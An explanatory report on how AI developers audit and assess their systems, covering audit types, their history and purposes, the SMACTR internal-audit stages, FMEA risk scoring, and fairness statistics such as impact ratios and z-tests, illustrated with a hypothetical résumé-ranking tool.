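# Algorithmic auditing and impact assessment by AI developers: purposes, methods and incentives

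## What are algorithmic audits and impact assessments, and what are they for?

An algorithmic audit is a check of an AI system, or of the way a company builds and runs it, against a stated standard. An impact assessment is a structured forecast of whom a system may affect and how, along with the measures planned in response. AI developers use both to find faults, foresee harm and show others that a system is sound. They may use their own staff or hire outsiders. Journalists, academics and regulators also audit AI systems, often without the company's help. The systems range from narrow decision tools, such as software that screens job applicants, to the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

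The field is young and its terms are loosely defined. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed the field and listed 438 people and 189 organisations whose work was algorithmic auditing or close to it. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, one of the experts they interviewed, said that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point".

### One tool, two kinds of question

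A company might sell software that ranks job applicants. The software is trained on the records of past employees to predict who will stay in a job longest, and an employer who buys it interviews only the applicants ranked near the top.

An auditor of this tool needs results and a standard to compare them with. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have applied through it, and it put 300 of the men and 210 of the women on the interview list. The selection rates are 30% and 21%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio for women is 0.7. If the company has promised its customers a ratio of at least 0.8, the tool fails. The auditor could instead test accuracy, security or compliance with a data protection law, but would still be checking the tool against a requirement written down beforehand. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022)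 similarly defines audits as comparisons of a product's real behaviour with clearly stated expectations. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, because the people relying on it need something they can act on.

An impact assessment starts earlier and is more open-ended. Before the tool ranks anyone, its developer asks who it could disadvantage and why. Software that predicts length of stay may give lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, including women who took time out to raise children and anyone who has had a long illness. Employers may treat the ranking as final and stop reading applications. The developer then writes down how it will address each problem. It might predict something other than length of stay, or tell employers to read a sample of the low-ranked applications.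 Nobody can compute the real impact ratio at this stage because the tool hasn't ranked any real applicants. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst's definition, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), also requires the developer to publish the findings or report them to a regulator.

The ratio of 0.7 is relevant to disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or tool disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US statute against discrimination at work, showing this unequal effect is only the first step in proving a violation. The employer can respond that the practice is necessary for the business, and the question is then whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. Selbst argues that these later steps amount to asking whether the employer was at fault, and that an employer using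 a competently built model will often win.

In the example, the software company is the developer, which builds the system, and the employer is the deployer, which uses it. Each knows things the other does not. The developer knows what data the model learned from and what it predicts, and the employer knows who applies and how far down the list the interviews go. A developer's tests can therefore miss what happens in use. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes such a dispute over Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, ran photographs of members of Congress through the service and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the group had not used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The group replied that it had used the default setting of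 80%, which was therefore probably closer to what police departments would use.

The company that trains a general-purpose model often also sells access to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, focuses on developers because an improvement to the underlying model carries over to every product built on it. The paper acknowledges that each high-risk use still needs a separate assessment.

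### Four practices under two names

Writers do not keep to these definitions. Vecchione and colleagues found that people call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) applies the word to legal compliance checks, security tests, studies of how people work with a system's output, and research on the effects of products with millions of users. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology itself, and "assurance" for examinations of both the technology and the process behind it.

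The terms "algorithmic audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment" cover four distinct practices, according to *Examining the Black Box* (2020), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the charity DataKind UK. The report is still the most useful attempt to distinguish them.

| Practice | Usual name | When | Who usually does it | Applied to the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
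| Bias audit | Audit | After the system is in use | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | Send in matched applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rankings |
| Regulatory inspection | Audit | After the system is in use, sometimes continuously | Regulators, compliance professionals | Check data, code, paperwork and office practice against employment and privacy law |
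| Risk assessment | Impact assessment | Before the system is in use | The system's creator or buyer | Ask which applicants could lose out, and plan changes |
| Impact evaluation | Impact assessment | After the system is in use | Researchers, policymakers | Compare who got hired before and after the employer adopted the tool |

A bias audit needs a specific hypothesis, which limits what it can establish. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a tool that treats men and women alike may still discriminate on other grounds. An inspection covers far more but requires the company's cooperation or a regulator with legal powers. The column on who does the work shows who usually does it, but there are exceptions. For example, the institute describes a company running a bias audit on its own hiring system. Below, "impact assessment" means the kind done before release unless otherwise stated.

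### Who does the auditing, and who pays

The clearest way to sort audits is by the auditor's relation to the developer. In an internal audit, the developer's staff examine the system. In a commissioned audit, the developer hires outsiders to examine it. In an uncommissioned audit, outsiders examine it without a contract with the developer.

Internal auditors have the best access and can take a problem straight to the engineers who can fix it, but the public rarely learns what they found. Costanza-Chock and colleagues cite Amazon as a well-known exception. The press reported in 2018 that the company had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Their example of a commissioned audit is that of pymetrics, a candidate-screening company that let contracted academics examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. Uncommissioned audits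 have done the most to raise public awareness of harm. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica analysed software that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

Many papers instead classify audits as first-, second- or third-party, but they define these terms differently. Costanza-Chock and colleagues count a hired contractor as a second party and reserve "third party" for someone with no contractual tie to the developer. Raji and colleagues follow an older convention from other industries, in which the second party is a customer, or someone the customer hires, and a third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. Their example of a third-party audit is Facebook's hiring of a non-profit organisation to study its effects on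 human rights in Myanmar. Under Costanza-Chock and colleagues' definition, that audit is second-party, although the two papers appeared in the same year and share an author, Deborah Raji. The difference matters to people in the field. When pymetrics advertised its examination as a third-party audit, many researchers signed an open letter of protest because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

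Statutes usually follow the looser usage. An Illinois bill on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, requires the large ones to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance. The legislature passed it in May 2026. Earlier drafts of a California law on frontier developers referred to retaining "an independent third-party auditor", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 813* (2026). Retaining an auditor means hiring one, so the third party in such laws is normally a commissioned auditor, paid by the developer. SB 813, as the committee received it, adds to the confusion by defining an AI auditor as someone who conducts an audit "on behalf of a third party", which makes the third party the client.

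### Where the practices came from

Financial auditing supplied the idea of an inspection against rules, but algorithmic bias audits descend from the audit study in social science, in which researchers take part in a process, such as renting a flat, to see whether it treats people equally. Vecchione and colleagues trace the audit study to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination that was not yet illegal. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which Black and white testers looked for homes. Later researchers preferred post and fax because they could control everything on paper. In one famous study, researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with résumés that varied the applicant's apparent race, and employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often.

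American Airlines launched a booking system called SABRE in 1960, and it came to list many airlines' flights. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts how the airline's employees noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when it was not the best one. The employees began to choose sorting criteria that matched particular features of American's own flights, a practice they called "screen science". Travel agents and rival airlines saw that the top result was often an American flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives, and federal investigations followed. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the bias and told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for having built the system. In 1984 the regulator required booking systems to disclose their sorting criteria, and the weight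 of each, to anyone who asked.

No such rule covered the internet platforms of 2014, so Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing them from outside. Researchers could create fictitious users, much as earlier researchers had created fictitious job-seekers, and record what the platform showed to each. They would need many systematic comparisons, because one or two trials would prove little on a site that personalises its results. The housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, whereas researchers auditing an algorithm would usually be accusing one named company.

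Impact assessments have a separate history. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to write a statement of a project's environmental effects before going ahead, and the idea spread to privacy and human rights. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report from the AI Now Institute, proposed similar assessments for the automated systems that governments buy. An agency would announce a system before acquiring it and assess its effects on fairness and due process. The public could comment, outside researchers would get access, and people harmed by the system could challenge the result. The report contrasted this with the data protection assessments required by European law, which companies and agencies need not share with the public. In 2020, Canada's government adopted a narrower version, an online questionnaire that sets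 the level of safeguards a federal system needs.

Companies began doing both kinds of work themselves at about this time. Google researchers released a five-stage framework for internal audits in 2020, running from scoping to a final review. Twitter, Facebook and Microsoft built teams for the work, and Microsoft published a template for impact assessments in 2022. The AI Now Institute (2023), by then a critic of the trend, observed that the industry was leading the design of its own checks. It also noted how easily companies could drop them, as when Twitter cut its team after Elon Musk's takeover in 2022 and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023. With the rise of general-purpose models, audits have since expanded beyond discrimination to cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

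### What they are for

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, groups the aims of audits and impact assessments under four verbs: inform, evaluate, communicate and change. Bogen writes that developers mostly see them as a way to manage business risk, while advocates hope they will produce evidence that regulators can use against developers. A finer division is more useful to a developer deciding what to commission.

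The most obvious purpose is to find faults before release, when they are easier to fix. This is the first of two aims that Selbst ascribes to impact assessments: to make the people who build a system think methodically about its effects before it goes into use. In the hiring tool, the fault may lie in the choice of what to predict. Sales figures, length of stay and performance reviews are all defensible measures of a good employee, but they will favour different groups. Changing the measure is much easier in the first month of design than after fifty employers have come to depend on the rankings. Outsiders can also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then corrected.

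Another purpose of audits and assessments is to decide whether to go ahead with a system, which requires a threshold as well as a list of faults. Bogen recommends that evaluators set the range of acceptable results before they run the test, to guard against deciding afterwards that whatever the tool scored was good enough. A company may be tempted to do that because it is judging whether its system is ready while competing to sell it.

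Another purpose is to keep a record of design decisions. An applicant who sues over the hiring tool will need to know why the developer chose to predict length of stay, whether it tried other measures, and what better data would have cost. Without documents from the time of design, a court can hardly decide whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. In 2021, Selbst saw no regulatory incentive for companies to do that testing or record the answers.

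Customers and regulators want assurance, meaning grounds for confidence in a system they cannot inspect themselves. An employer with no data scientists cannot check a vendor's claim of fairness. If a credible auditor has checked the claim once, every customer can rely on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that careful developers gain most from this. Where buyers cannot tell good systems from bad, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. The paper also lists commercial benefits such as an advantage in procurement, easier insurance, and evidence to use in court.

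The last purpose is to teach regulators how systems work, which benefits the public more than the company. Lawmakers know that hiring software can discriminate, but they know little about which design decisions cause it. Selbst's second aim for impact assessments is to document those decisions and the reasons for them, so that the public can hold companies to account and legislators can later write more precise rules. He thinks this aim is more achievable than early prevention, since regulators can learn from a whole industry's reports even if many companies comply half-heartedly. But he considers this approach second-best and admits a serious risk that, if reformers get only one chance to legislate, they may waste it on a law that mainly gathers information.

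### Learning and assurance pull apart

A developer would like a single exercise to serve all these purposes, but learning from an audit requires candour, and using an audit for assurance gives the developer an incentive to seek a clean result.

Suppose an engineer at the hiring-software company suspects that the tool penalises career gaps. If the audit is meant to improve the tool, she should write down her suspicion at once, with her guesses about the cause and a rough estimate of how many people it has hurt. If the report will go to customers, including this may lose the company a sale. If the report could reach a court, the company's lawyers may ask her not to write it down. She can produce a clean report without lying by testing only what the standard names, choosing a standard the tool already meets, and leaving out vague suspicions. Raji and colleagues observe that internal auditors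 tend to prioritise the concerns of regulators and customers, mainly to reduce liability, and sometimes focus on whatever is easiest to measure.

Learning and assurance call for different auditors. Insiders who can see everything and whose notes stay private are best placed for learning, while assurance needs people who have no stake in the answer and who publish it. The questions differ too, as in Bogen's example of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to provoke bad outputs. A company that wants to discover unforeseen harms should invite a wide variety of people and let them try anything, but a few specialists following a fixed protocol are better for finding out whether a particular safeguard holds. A company's report that its model passed the specialist test gives no information about harms that nobody thought to look for.

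Selbst expects the conflict to damage his first aim most, because companies that care only about compliance will put avoiding liability ahead of looking hard for social harm. He bases this prediction on organisational theory and experience with other regulation, and he allows that some companies go beyond what the law requires. He is more optimistic about teaching regulators, but the same objection seems to apply there. A company that fears its documents will be used against it will write reports that reveal little, and regulators may not learn much even from a large number of them.

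One partial remedy is to find and fix weaknesses privately before certifying the system. In penetration testing, a company invites hackers to break into its systems. They report weaknesses privately, the company repairs them, and the testers try again. An auditor can then certify the repaired system. In a related approach, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from lighter checks that largely trust what the developer says to investigations meant to rule out deliberate deception. The paper argues that a single kind of audit would be too weak where the stakes are highest and needlessly demanding elsewhere. Neither approach removes the engineer's problem, because her private note about career gaps still exists after the tool has passed, and someone may later ask to see it.

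## How does a developer audit its own system, step by step?

Internal AI auditing as a documented procedure goes back to SMACTR, a five-stage framework that Google researchers released in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). The stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Most of the ideas come from older industries. Makers of medical devices, for example, must document how they designed a product as well as show that it works. In SMACTR, a dedicated team of employees audits an AI system during development and finishes before launch, when the company can still drop the product. Unlike the way most AI companies build products, the work is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", according to Raji and colleagues.

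The hiring software company from the earlier example has a new version of its tool, which reads résumés and ranks applicants by how long they are likely to stay in the job. No customer uses it yet. An audit team that had no part in building it now goes through the five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Main documents | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors review the tool's purpose and whom it could harm | Product requirements and company principles (from the product team); ethical review and social impact assessment (from the auditors) | What standard to apply and where to look for harm |
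| Mapping | Auditors interview the people who built the tool and start listing possible failures | Map of people and responsibilities, system overview, interview findings, first failure analysis | What to test first |
| Artifact collection | Auditors gather the product team's records | Checklist, model card, datasheet | Whether testing can start |
| Testing | Auditors measure the tool's behaviour and try to make it fail | Test results, risk chart | Which risks are serious |
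| Reflection | Auditors and engineers compare the results with the company's principles | Final failure analysis, repair plan, design history file, summary report | Whether to release, repair or abandon the tool |

### Scoping

The product team gives the auditors a description of what the tool must do and a statement of the company's principles. Suppose the company promises that the tool will not disadvantage men or women. That promise is too vague to test, so the auditors and the product team agree that the impact ratio should be at least 0.8 at the cut-off customers use.

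The auditors then write an ethical review of who the tool could affect and how, and a social impact assessment that rates how serious each harm would be. They work very little with the tool at this stage. Raji and colleagues recommend including independent experts and people from marginalised groups, since developers often cannot see their own assumptions. The auditors also look at what happened to similar products, such as the hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned.

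SMACTR applies once a company has chosen a system to audit. Raji and colleagues don't specify how to make that choice, so a company could follow every step on a harmless product and never audit its riskiest one.

### Mapping, and the list of possible failures

Next, the auditors find out how the team built the tool. They interview engineers and managers, record who is responsible for what, and read any surviving documents on earlier versions. Raji and colleagues compare this to an ethnographer's fieldwork. Design decisions that each made sense to the person who made them may still combine badly, and people will mention things in interviews that no metric captures. In this case, an engineer mentions that the software calculates the months since each applicant's last job, which might lead the tool to penalise career gaps.

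The auditors enter the suspicion in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways a product could fail, with the causes and consequences of each failure and the measures against it. The method comes from a 1949 US military procedure, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to examine ethical risks in AI products.

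In a common version of FMEA, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability, then multiplies the scores to get a "risk priority number". A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to detect. Suppose the auditors give the career-gap problem 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detectability. Its number is 8 × 5 × 6 = 240. Another possible failure is an outage that loses every application sent that day. This would be worse for the people affected, so it gets 9 for severity, but it is rare (2 for occurrence) and customers would soon notice it (3 for detectability). Its number is 9 × 2 × 3 = 54, so the auditors will test career gaps first.

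In the main text of their paper, Raji and colleagues use a simpler version without the three-way multiplication. Their risk chart combines only severity and likelihood into a grade of high, mid or low. (*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses "FMEA" for a method that does not rank failures, and calls the version that does a "failure mode, effects and criticality analysis".) Leaving out detectability makes scoring easier but omits information that matters for hiring software. An applicant whom the tool ranks too low gets a standard rejection and has no reason to complain. A chart without detectability would give that failure the same grade as an equally severe and likely one that a recruiter would spot within a day.

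The three-score version has its own problem because its scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) sets out an occurrence scale that starts below 0.01% of cases and ends above 5%. The frequency rises at least 500-fold, while a score that runs from 1 to 10 rises only tenfold. Multiplying such scores can rank a catastrophic failure with scores of 10, 2 and 4 (a product of 80) below a fairly minor one with scores of 4, 5 and 5 (a product of 100).

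Multiplying the scores also magnifies disagreement between auditors. If one auditor scores the career-gap problem a point lower on every scale and another scores it a point higher, their results are 140 and 378. It seems best to use the product only to rank failures roughly, and to discuss every high-severity failure whatever its rank.

### What others have added to the failure analysis

Most additions to this stage since 2020 concern which failures belong on the list. *The ML FMEA in Action* describes a version of FMEA for machine learning with two new steps. In one, auditors define the problem and analyse the hazards of the whole system before looking at components. In the other, they examine how the developer constructs the "ground truth", the outcomes that the model learns to predict. For the hiring tool, they would examine the decision to treat a long stay as the sign of a good employee.

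*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) links each failure it lists to its causes, signals that would reveal it and controls that would contain it. The failures include changes in outside software that the system relies on and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The list also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can fail when planning or acting, and groups of agents, which can fail when communicating with each other. The hiring company would need the entries on agents if it replaced its ranking tool with an agent that searched for candidates and wrote to them.

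In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), analysts rate the impact and likelihood of each hazard and discuss their differences until they agree. They also record the hazards to which they assign no risk, so that a later team can question the assumption. Language models can quickly draft a failure analysis and suggest failures that a team has missed, but people still have to check the results. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that the models score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently.

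A more basic criticism is that FMEA examines a system part by part, and some harms occur when every part works as intended. Suppose recruiters come to trust the ranking and stop reading the lower half of the list. The new employees then resemble the old ones, and the next version of the tool learns from their records, even though no component has failed. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) compares FMEA with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe states of the whole system that does not depend on failures or estimates of likelihood. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applies both methods to the development of a text-to-image system. A company with time for only one might choose FMEA because it is simpler, but it should still ask what would happen if the tool worked perfectly and everyone relied on it.

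### Artifact collection

The auditors now gather the records that the product team should have written while building the system. Two of these have become standard in AI. A model card describes what a model is for, how its developers built it and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and how it was collected. Raji and colleagues describe an invented company that wants to detect smiles in a photo booth. The datasheet for its training photographs shows a fairly even balance of men and women, but more than three quarters of the people pictured are 45 or younger.

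The hiring tool's datasheet might show that the training records cover only people whom past employers hired. If so, the model has learned nothing about how rejected applicants would have done on the job, which limits what the auditors can test.

Auditors use a checklist to find missing documents. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions, because they turn the exercise into box-ticking. "Describe how you checked the data for bias" is better than "Did you check the data for bias?" If a document is missing, the auditors may write it themselves or require the product team to do so. This is better than having no document, but an explanation reconstructed a year after a decision is weaker evidence than a note written at the time. Testing begins once the auditors have what they need.

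### Testing: selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Raji and colleagues do not prescribe particular tests, because systems differ too much, but they say the failure analysis should set the priorities. The auditors therefore begin with career gaps. They write 100 pairs of résumés, identical except for an 18-month gap in one of each pair, and run them through the tool. In 70 pairs, the applicant with the gap ranks much lower. The auditors raise the occurrence score from 5 to 8, which raises the risk priority number from 240 to 384.

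This is an adversarial test, in which the tester picks inputs likely to cause trouble. Raji and colleagues use such tests to estimate how likely a failure is. But the 70% figure applies only to the auditors' test résumés, and how many real applicants the fault affects depends on how many have long gaps.

The auditors also need to know how the tool treats ordinary applicants, so they run it on 1,800 past applications, from 1,000 men and 800 women. They want the selection rate for each sex and the impact ratio, which compares the two. But this tool only ranks people, and *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) found no agreed way to apply these measures to a ranking. Companies can choose a cut-off and count everyone above it as selected.

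Suppose customers usually interview the top 640 out of 1,800. The tool puts 400 of the 1,000 men and 240 of the 800 women in that group. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A stricter cut-off could change the ratio. If only 100 men and 48 women made the list, the rates would be 10% and 6%, and the ratio would be 0.6. The auditors should therefore try every cut-off that customers are likely to use.

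A ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate is a warning sign of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb, and a ratio below 0.8 does not by itself break the law.

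The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of them, and the National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026. But the experts in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers not to abandon this kind of analysis.

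### Could the gap be chance?

The impact ratio does not take account of how many people the auditors tested. A common way to do this is a two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap between two rates with the gap that chance alone would typically produce. The formula is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. Here p is 640 / 1,800, or about 0.356. The bottom of the fraction comes to 0.0227, so z = 0.10 / 0.0227, or about 4.4. If the tool really selected men and women at the same rate, a gap this large would turn up about once in 100,000 tests. Statisticians usually call a result significant when z is above about 2.

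Suppose the auditors had only 45 applications, and the tool selected 10 of 25 men and 6 of 20 women. The rates are still 40% and 30%, and the ratio is still 0.75, but z is only about 0.7. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. If the tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.875 and the tool would have passed.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,700 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.94, which passes the four-fifths rule, but z is about 4.2, so the gap is almost certainly real. The company then has to decide whether the gap is big enough to matter. An audit report should give the ratio, the z-value and the number of people in each group, because any one of these can mislead on its own.

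Sample size becomes a bigger problem when auditors check combinations such as Black women or Hispanic men. They should check them, because a tool can treat women fairly on average and still disadvantage some of them. New York City's compulsory bias audits include such combinations, but the city's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) explains that auditors may leave out a category with less than 2% of the data. In a sample of 1,800, they could leave out any group of fewer than 36 people.

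### Testing: error rates, and why the measures conflict

Selection rates measure how many applicants got through, but not whether the tool judged them correctly. Suppose for now that the auditors know which of the 1,800 applicants would have stayed for two years, and call these people suitable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 800 |
| Suitable applicants | 600 | 320 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 360 (60%) | 192 (60%) |
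| Unsuitable applicants selected | 40 (10%) | 48 (10%) |
| All applicants selected | 400 (40%) | 240 (30%) |
| Share of those selected who are suitable | 90% | 80% |

For both men and women, the tool rejects 40% of suitable applicants and accepts 10% of unsuitable ones. By these measures it treats the sexes alike, yet the impact ratio is 0.75. A recruiter might instead complain that the women on the interview list are less likely to be suitable than the men.

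The table is correct. A group's selection rate equals the false acceptance rate plus the share of suitable people multiplied by the difference between the correct and false acceptance rates. For men this is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.40, and for women it is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.30. When one group has a larger share of suitable people, any better-than-chance tool with equal error rates will select a higher proportion of that group. If the engineers equalise the selection rates, the error rates will differ.

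The choice of measure depends largely on whether the company believes that 60% of the men and only 40% of the women are suitable. If women left their jobs because employers refused to let them work part-time after having children, the figures reflect the employers' policies more than the women's suitability. Equal error rates would then reproduce the effect of those policies in the new tool. If the company has good reason to trust the figures, forcing equal selection rates will mean interviewing more people who are likely to leave. Raji and colleagues describe a similar choice, between reducing false acceptances and reducing false rejections, as a question of values, and say that the organisation has to state its values.

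In reality, the auditors could not fill in most of this table. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) that a company may see outcomes only for the people it selected. Nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Selection rates can be calculated without outcomes, which is one reason they are so popular.

However, a tool with equal selection rates can still be bad. One that picks the best 40% of men and a random 40% of women has a perfect impact ratio of 1.0, but good female candidates have no better chance of being picked than poor ones. Raghavan and colleagues call this problem differential validity, meaning that an assessment ranks one group's members more accurately than another's. They recommend monitoring it and note that companies have little legal incentive to do so. In April 2019 they reviewed the websites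 of 18 companies that sold hiring assessments. Seven discussed compliance or adverse impact, and every company that made concrete claims about removing bias focused on equal outcomes.

### Missing demographic data

All of these tests require the auditors to know which group each applicant belongs to. Employers usually don't collect some of this information, such as sexual orientation, and applicants may decline to give the rest. The auditors can ask people to volunteer it, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. The auditors can also guess an applicant's sex from a first name, which introduces errors.

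Such errors tend to make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose the auditors guess the sex of the 1,800 applicants and mislabel 10% of the men and 10% of the women. The group they label "men" contains 900 men and 80 women, and the tool selects about 39% of them. The group they label "women" contains 720 women and 100 men, and the tool selects about 31%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to almost 0.80, although the tool has not changed. Auditors who rely on guesses should test them on a sample of people whose sex they know and correct for the error rate.

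### Reflection: the search for a less discriminatory model

The auditors now have a ratio of 0.75 against a target of 0.8, a z-value of 4.4 and a likely cause. They update the failure analysis and work out a repair plan with the engineers. The obvious first step is to remove the feature that counts the months since an applicant's last job, then test again.

Raghavan and colleagues found that by 2019 HireVue and pymetrics, two sellers of hiring assessments, were removing features closely correlated with a protected characteristic or giving them less weight. Both companies said that this could greatly reduce the disparity with little effect on accuracy. But these features may also contain useful information. In theory, a company could lose less of it by ranking men and women separately and taking the same share of each, but US law has banned this since 1991. The companies therefore use protected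 characteristics when building and testing a model, but not as inputs to the finished model.

Removing features one at a time is a limited version of the search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap between groups. Such models often exist because of model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains that two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. The engineers may not need a new design, because training usually involves some randomness, such as the order in which the model sees the data. Running the same program again can therefore produce a model with similar accuracy and a different gap.

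In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much searching for a less discriminatory model helps. They trained about 4 million small models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Most of the benefit came early, and after about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. Training all 4 million models would cost about $165 at the prices they quote for rented computers.

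These results probably overstate the method's benefit. Each model learned from a sample of only 3,000 records, whereas a lender may have millions. Hays and colleagues expect that with more data, retrained models would be more alike, leaving less to gain from the method, and each would be more expensive to train.

A company also needs a way to justify stopping, since a critic can always say that the next model might have been better. Hays and colleagues' rule is to stop when the expected improvement from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. Nobody knows the expected improvement, but they derive an upper limit for it. The next model cannot reduce the gap by more than the whole of the smallest gap found so far. After t models, with 95% confidence, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is at most

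1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Multiplying the two gives the limit on the expected improvement. Suppose the hiring company has trained 60 models and the smallest gap is 4 percentage points. The formula gives a chance of at most 11.3%, so the limit is 0.45 of a point. After 500 models with the same smallest gap, it would be 0.07 of a point. The formula is cautious, and in many of the experiments it required training tens more models than necessary, but it gives the company a figure to show a regulator or a court. That figure covers only retraining, and the company might do better by collecting different data or predicting something other than length of stay.

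Laufer and colleagues warn that comparing models this way can mislead, because someone can almost always construct a model that looks both accurate and fair on a fixed set of past applicants, if only by memorising it. Such a model would be useless for new applicants. The engineers should therefore keep some applications out of the search and use them only to check the chosen model. A milder version of the problem remains even when the engineers search honestly, because the model with the smallest gap out of 60 probably got that result partly by luck.

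Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding a model with a smaller gap at a given level of usefulness is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They argue that this difficulty should rarely matter in practice, though a company might cite it as an excuse for not searching. In their experiments, randomly generated alternatives sometimes reduced the gap on new data, in some cases with no loss of usefulness.

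### When the model is too big to retrain

A developer can cheaply train 60 versions of a small model, but may not be able to afford 60 versions of a large one that analyses free text and video interviews. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), Cen, Karthik and colleagues propose using small models to estimate what a large one could achieve. They designed the method for people suing over discrimination who lack the money and access to build a rival model, but note that developers can use it too.

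Each model is a point on a graph, with the gap in selection rates on the horizontal axis and prediction error on the vertical axis. The best possible models form a curve, called the Pareto frontier, along which reducing the gap means increasing the error. If the company's model lies on the curve, no model of the same size and accuracy would be a less discriminatory alternative. If it lies well to the right of the curve, the company could have had a smaller gap without losing accuracy.

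To find the curve, an auditor trains several small models, adding a penalty for unequal selection rates and making it stronger or weaker each time. The auditor then fits a formula to the results. It has seven unknown constants, so seven good models are the bare minimum. Leaving aside the part that gives the curve its shape, the lowest achievable error is

C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄

where N is the size of the model and D is the amount of training data. Putting in the size and data of the large model gives an estimate of its frontier.

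According to this formula, more computing power or data lowers the whole curve by the same amount, whatever the gap. A company that can afford a bigger model could therefore shrink the gap without losing accuracy. The returns diminish, however. The exponents C₃ and C₄ are often set at 0.5, which means that halving the error caused by too little data takes four times as much data.

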